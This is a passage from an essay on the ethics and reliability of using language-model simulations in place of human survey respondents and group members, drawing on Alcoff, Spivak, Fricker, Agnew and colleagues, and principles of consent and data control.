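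Anthis and colleagues propose using simulations now for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. Simulations are reasonable for choosing which messages to test on people, but risky for deciding how many people to test. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. Claude's best simulations typically produced effects 4.9 times too large, so a researcher who relied on them would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants she needed.

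## Whether a model may speak for a group

Suppose the remedies worked perfectly, and a model could predict how each of a town's 6,000 voters would vote on reopening a quarry. Its forecasts of the last ten referendums were exactly right, and it now predicts 3,100 votes in favour and 2,900 against. Would the town still need to hold the vote?

The town uses the vote to make a decision as well as to find out what people want, so a forecast of the result isn't enough reason to cancel it. Similarly, a bank still needs a husband's signature on a mortgage even if his wife knows for certain that he will sign. The forecast also assumes a campaign in which some voters would hear about the dust or the jobs for the first time. If the council cancels the vote and acts on the forecast, it relies on the outcome of a debate that never took place. The 2,900 people on the losing side could have watched the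 votes being counted, but now they have to trust whoever runs the model.

The town could reasonably hand some decisions over to the model. Few people would insist on voting about the colour of the bins, and they could vote once to let the model settle such things. Its accuracy would be a good reason to do that, but its authority would still come from their vote. Wang and colleagues cite a warning from a scholar named Geddes that easy prediction may instead create pressure against letting people decide for themselves, because doing so will seem burdensome by comparison.

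Stand-ins more often replace polls, whose results aren't binding. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center still thinks pollsters should ask real people, even if AI learns to imitate their answers more accurately, because polls give the public a voice by telling leaders what hardships people face and what they want done. Recht suspects that pollsters could already drop their interviews and still predict elections well, because they rely on predictive models to correct unrepresentative samples, though he wouldn't call the result a measurement. A minister could learn as much from a perfect forecast of people's complaints as from a poll, but people couldn't expect her to reply to complaints they hadn't made to her.

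Even if a model predicted poll answers perfectly, researchers would still need to poll people, because they couldn't otherwise tell when its predictions had stopped being accurate. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, point out that a model trained before 2018 would have missed the change in social media users' worries about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March of that year. A model with access to the news could use reports of such a scandal, but those reports wouldn't include people's reactions until somebody had asked for them.

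### The argument against replacement

The case against letting even an accurate model replace a group's members draws on several authors. Put together, it has five premises:

1. What a statement means, and whether it is true, depends partly on who makes it (the philosopher Linda Alcoff).
2. When privileged people speak for less privileged people, they often make things worse for them (also Alcoff).
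3. Portraying a group, however well, doesn't give anyone the authority to act for it (the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak).
4. Overlooking people as sources of knowledge, out of prejudice, wrongs them (the philosopher Miranda Fricker).
5. Taking part in research should give people some power over it, and a simulated participant gives them none (Agnew and colleagues).

Only the last of these authors were writing about language models, and all five premises have serious replies.

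### Speaking for others

Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether academics may legitimately speak for people who are unlike them or less privileged. One of her opening cases resembles persona prompting. The Canadian writer Anne Cameron had written about Native women's lives in the first person, as though she were one of them. By Alcoff's account, a group of Native Canadian writers at a 1988 feminist book fair in Montreal asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering Native authors, and she agreed. Their objection would hold even if the books were accurate in every detail. A company that sells simulated Native respondents could likewise take work and attention from real ones, however accurate its product.

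The premise about meaning and truth counts most against first-person answers. "We are tired of being studied" is a complaint when a member of the group says it, but not when a model produces it. But "62% of the group say they are tired of being studied" is true or false whoever reports it. Alcoff would object to such a sharp distinction, because she thinks that people who speak *about* others also construct a picture of them from their own position. That is a fair point about how researchers choose questions and categories, but it doesn't make the percentage false.

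Plenty of evidence supports the premise about harm. Wang and colleagues cite autism, where relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. A stand-in that sounds like an outsider, as their personas of people with impaired vision did, could repeat this. The history shows that this danger is common, but a more faithful stand-in would presumably do less of this harm.

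Pollsters and ethnographers also speak for others. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people reports the views of millions who were never asked, so speaking for people who weren't asked can't by itself be the objection to using a model. In a good poll, however, nearly every adult has some chance of being selected, and those selected can refuse or say something nobody expected.

Alcoff does not recommend silence either. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her essay, lists her reasons: silence can mean giving up on political change or be a way to avoid criticism, and some people are in no position to speak for themselves. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak and how their position affects what they say, take responsibility for it, and consider its likely effects. A company could do most of this for its stand-in, but it would struggle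 to explain the model's position, since developers seldom publish whose writing a model learned from.

Speaking for a group can be better than staying silent. In *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, a Stanford University interview about her 2024 book on unelected spokespeople, Salkin points out that undocumented Americans who speak up risk deportation, and that scholars in repressive countries risk prison. She thinks outsiders may speak for such people and may even have a duty to. This is the best argument for using models to simulate groups that no survey reaches.

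An outsider who speaks for a group needs to know something about its members. An advocate for undocumented immigrants has usually met some, but a model has to rely on text. Wang and colleagues note that training data is unlikely to represent people who have never been online (37% of the world, by an estimate from the early 2020s) or cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by speech. A ministry with no data on nomadic herders knows about that gap. If it buys answers from 500 simulated herders, the resulting table of percentages obscures the gap and gives the ministry less reason to interview real herders. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) recommends that researchers label synthetic answers wherever they appear, which would at least keep the gap visible.

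### Portrait and proxy

English uses "represent" for two things that German can keep apart. *Vertreten* means to speak or act for someone, as a member of parliament does, and *darstellen* means to depict, as a painter does. Spivak (1988), in *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, compares them to a proxy and a portrait. (Subalterns are people so far from power that those who have it don't hear them.)

Her main example is Karl Marx's account of French smallholders around 1850. Millions of families lived in the same conditions but had no organisation through which to act together. Marx wrote that they "cannot represent themselves; they must be represented", using the verb *vertreten*. Their representative was Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, who claimed to protect them and ruled as their master. Describing the smallholders accurately would not have made someone their delegate, and Bonaparte could act for them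 without resembling them.

Spivak was criticizing the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, who thought intellectuals should stop representing the oppressed and let them speak for themselves. She replied that this made the intellectuals look transparent, as if they had no part in deciding who spoke and about what. A persona's use of "I" has a similar effect, because it leaves out the developer who trained the model and the client who wrote the question. *Justice After Identity*, a 2026 paper on language models and justice, calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

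A speaker can be right about what people want and still have no authority from them. In another of Alcoff's cases, Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's 1989 election, and President George H. W. Bush declared that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out. Bush was probably right, since they had just voted against Noriega's candidate, but they had not voted for the American invasion that followed.

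Spivak treats portrait and proxy as connected, and in practice a portrait can become a proxy. When officials use a model's answers about Jordanian values to draft a policy, those answers take the place of a consultation, even though nobody has appointed the model to speak for Jordanians. Townsend and Lupin describe people who become a group's representative informally, by taking on the role without anyone in the group objecting. A model could gain authority this way only if members knew that someone was using it and had somewhere to object. Neither is likely when an agency runs the simulation on its own computers.

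Asking members doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Berkowitz (2020), in *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, summarises the unease that Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Black American philosopher, feels when elite institutions ask him to speak for poor Black people. He thinks the practice does more to maintain elites than to change anything. An agency that replaces its model with one professor may get a worse portrait of the group, and it still won't have a proxy. A random sample of members would improve the portrait, but a proxy has to be someone the group has chosen or at least accepted.

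### Leaving people unasked

Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. *Think Interview* (Fricker and Law, 2023) describes two basic kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility, as when a doctor doesn't take a Black woman's report of chronic pain seriously. In its "pre-emptive" form, prejudice keeps some people from being consulted at all. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group has had too little part in forming shared concepts, so the concepts its members need to make an experience understood are missing.

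Replacing respondents with a model looks most like pre-emptive testimonial injustice, but Fricker's definition requires prejudice. A firm that simulates the whole population because interviews are expensive may be making a mistake, but it overlooks everyone equally. The charge fits better when a firm interviews the people who are easy to reach and simulates the rest. Its motive may still be cost, but the groups it leaves out will often be those that others have long ignored. This premise therefore counts more against selective replacement, which is what sellers of simulated hard-to-reach samples offer.

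Hermeneutical injustice is a problem even for an accurate model. In her 2007 book, Fricker describes how American women who met in the 1970s to compare their experiences at work found they had no name for what had happened to them and, through open conversation with one another, settled on "sexual harassment". A model trained on everything written before then might have predicted women's answers to every existing question about work. But none of those questions used the term, and accurate predictions would have given nobody a reason to add a question that did.

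People can also choose how they want others to describe them. Fricker has worked with Colombian women who suffered sexual violence during the civil war. They call themselves "victims" rather than "survivors" because they are demanding recognition as victims of crimes. A good model might learn to predict the word, but its prediction would not be a demand for recognition.

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares 193 human annotators with five open models in a study of stereotypes. Both rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

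The researchers measured how far the models' ratings would have to move along the scale to match people's. The average distance was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline of about 0.32, the amount by which people's own ratings differed from one trait to another. They also introduced a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which measures whether a model matches people about equally well for different groups. They set the pass mark at four-fifths, a threshold American regulators use to screen hiring for discrimination. All five models fell below it on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

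These errors are large and consistent, and a researcher who used the models to study prejudice would overstate it. But the comparison treats the annotators' ratings as the truth, and people may hide prejudice from a researcher. The score also measures only how closely a model's ratings match the annotators', so a model could get a perfect score without consulting any of the 193 annotators.

### Power and protection

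Agnew and colleagues reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants: thirteen papers, including the one by Argyle and colleagues, and three commercial products. Ten were in favour, five mixed and one critical.

| Motive | Proposals that mention it |
|---|---|
| Speed and scale | 14 |
| Lower cost | 8 |
| More diverse data | 8 |
| Protecting participants from harm | 6 |

They argue that replacing human participants with models conflicts with three aims of working with people. Representation means making participants' interests present and responding when those interests change. Inclusion means sharing power with participants, who can withhold data, drop out, complain or report an unethical study to the authorities. Understanding depends on a researcher's ability to imagine trading places with a participant. They imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory at night and nudges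 the mouse, recording a two on a seven-point scale of preference between websites. The researcher can't add this response to the results, because she has no reason to think the alien means the same thing by a two as a person does.

The point about power is strong for a housing project or a medical trial, where tenants or patients might change the plan, but weaker for an ordinary survey. Someone who fills in a ten-minute questionnaire has little influence over it beyond the right to refuse, and Agnew and colleagues concede that organisations often call shallow involvement "participation". Still, researchers can learn something from people's refusals. A model may refuse too, as Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did in the country studies, but that most likely reflects how its developer trained it, and researchers can't use it to learn what Jordanians or Kenyans would rather not discuss.

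Agnew and colleagues call the conflict intrinsic and say that better models can't remove it. But they also suggest that it might ease if participants helped set the agenda and then monitored whether the substitutes reflect their concerns, with the power to object and seek redress. If that would work, the conflict comes from excluding people, and a simulation that group members control could avoid it.

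Their technical criticisms don't undermine the motive of protecting participants. One proposal they reviewed would use models to test what to say to a suicidal person, an experiment nobody could ethically run on people at risk. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics calls this kind of use "incredibly risky", because wrong answers could shape treatment. Both sides have a point. A clinic could use simulated patients to discard the worst wordings before a supervised trial, but it shouldn't adopt a wording because simulated patients responded well to it. The argument for replacing people to protect them is much stronger where nobody's identity matters, as when a model takes over the unpleasant job of trying to provoke another model into writing abuse.

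### From least to most defensible

Wang and colleagues sort the reasons for putting an identity in a prompt into four kinds. They think the harm done by replacing people with a model depends on the kind of reason.

| Reason for naming the identity | Example | How defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent: having the identity is what makes the answer valid | What is it like to be a woman in America today? | Least |
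| Relevant: the identity affects the answer | What do you think about immigration? | Depends heavily on the use |
| Subjective: a labelling task on which people may differ | Is this message offensive? | Sometimes acceptable |
| Coverage: the aim is a wider range of ideas | What harm might this new app do? | Most |

Contingent questions come first because any sincere answer from a woman counts, while a model can only produce something that resembles an answer. Coverage comes last because the designer doesn't claim to report anyone's view.

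The case for using models in labelling tasks is weaker than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues found little misportrayal in these tasks, and consider a model acceptable for some datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. But developers use labels like these to build filters that remove text from later models' training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, found that they flag mentions of women and transgender people, and Central American content, too often. Human evaluators would have kept most of what the filters removed. Small labelling errors could therefore reduce how much of a group's own writing later models learn from.

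How the answers are used matters as much as why the model was prompted. Simulating opinions on immigration is a "relevant" case whether a newspaper does it to forecast an election or a government does it instead of consulting migrants. Voters will still vote after the forecast, but the migrants lose their only chance to be heard, so the government's simulation belongs near the top of the table.

Using models in pilot studies is easier to defend because people will still answer the real survey. Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher quoted by Scientific American, would allow synthetic data for preliminary testing if researchers set it aside once the study begins. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also defends using models to try out hypotheses, if researchers check the results against human data. But a simulated pilot can still keep people's views out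 of the survey. If simulated Nigerians all give the same answer about divorce, a researcher may cut the question, and real Nigerians never get to disagree about it. Simulated pilots are safer for finding confusing wording than for choosing topics.

### Consent and control

Consent is simplest for a digital twin. Someone who sits for a two-hour interview can agree to particular uses and later withdraw. The transcript is supplied in the model's prompt, so deleting it ends the simulation. A persona such as "Chinese, Buddhist" draws on the writing of many people who never agreed to this use, and removing one person's text from a trained model is difficult and would hardly change the answers. European data-protection law gives individuals a qualified right to object to the use of data about them, but a generic persona isn't about any identifiable individual, so any right to object to it would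 have to belong to the group.

Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in working out what such a right would involve. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, in response to open-data policies that encouraged sharing without asking who would gain or lose. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For a company that wanted to build a stand-in for a Māori tribe, they would mean roughly the following:

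- Collective benefit: the tribe gains something from the stand-in, such as better health services, and not only the company's clients.
- Authority to control: the tribe's own governing bodies decide whether the company may build it, what it may draw on and how it portrays them, and they can say no.
- Responsibility: the company tells the tribe who uses the answers and for what, and shows how this supports the tribe's control of its own affairs.
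- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including uses that the company didn't foresee at the start.

The principles are nonbinding guidance written for datasets, but they also cover how data represents Indigenous peoples, so it is reasonable to apply them to simulated answers. Enforcing them is harder, because anyone can type "You are a Māori woman" into a general-purpose model. In practice, the duties would have to fall on those who sell the answers or base decisions on them.

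Many groups, such as non-binary Americans or Catholics under thirty, have no governing body that could give or refuse permission on their behalf. A company that picked a few friendly members to approve its product would be open to Táíwò's objection. Under the more practical standard in *Justice After Identity*, affected people must be able to correct how a model portrays them, challenge how much weight it gets, and take part in the institutions that act on it. A company could come close to meeting this standard by showing the model's answers to a random panel of members, paying them, publishing their corrections, and letting them block uses they reject, but it could then survey those people directly instead.
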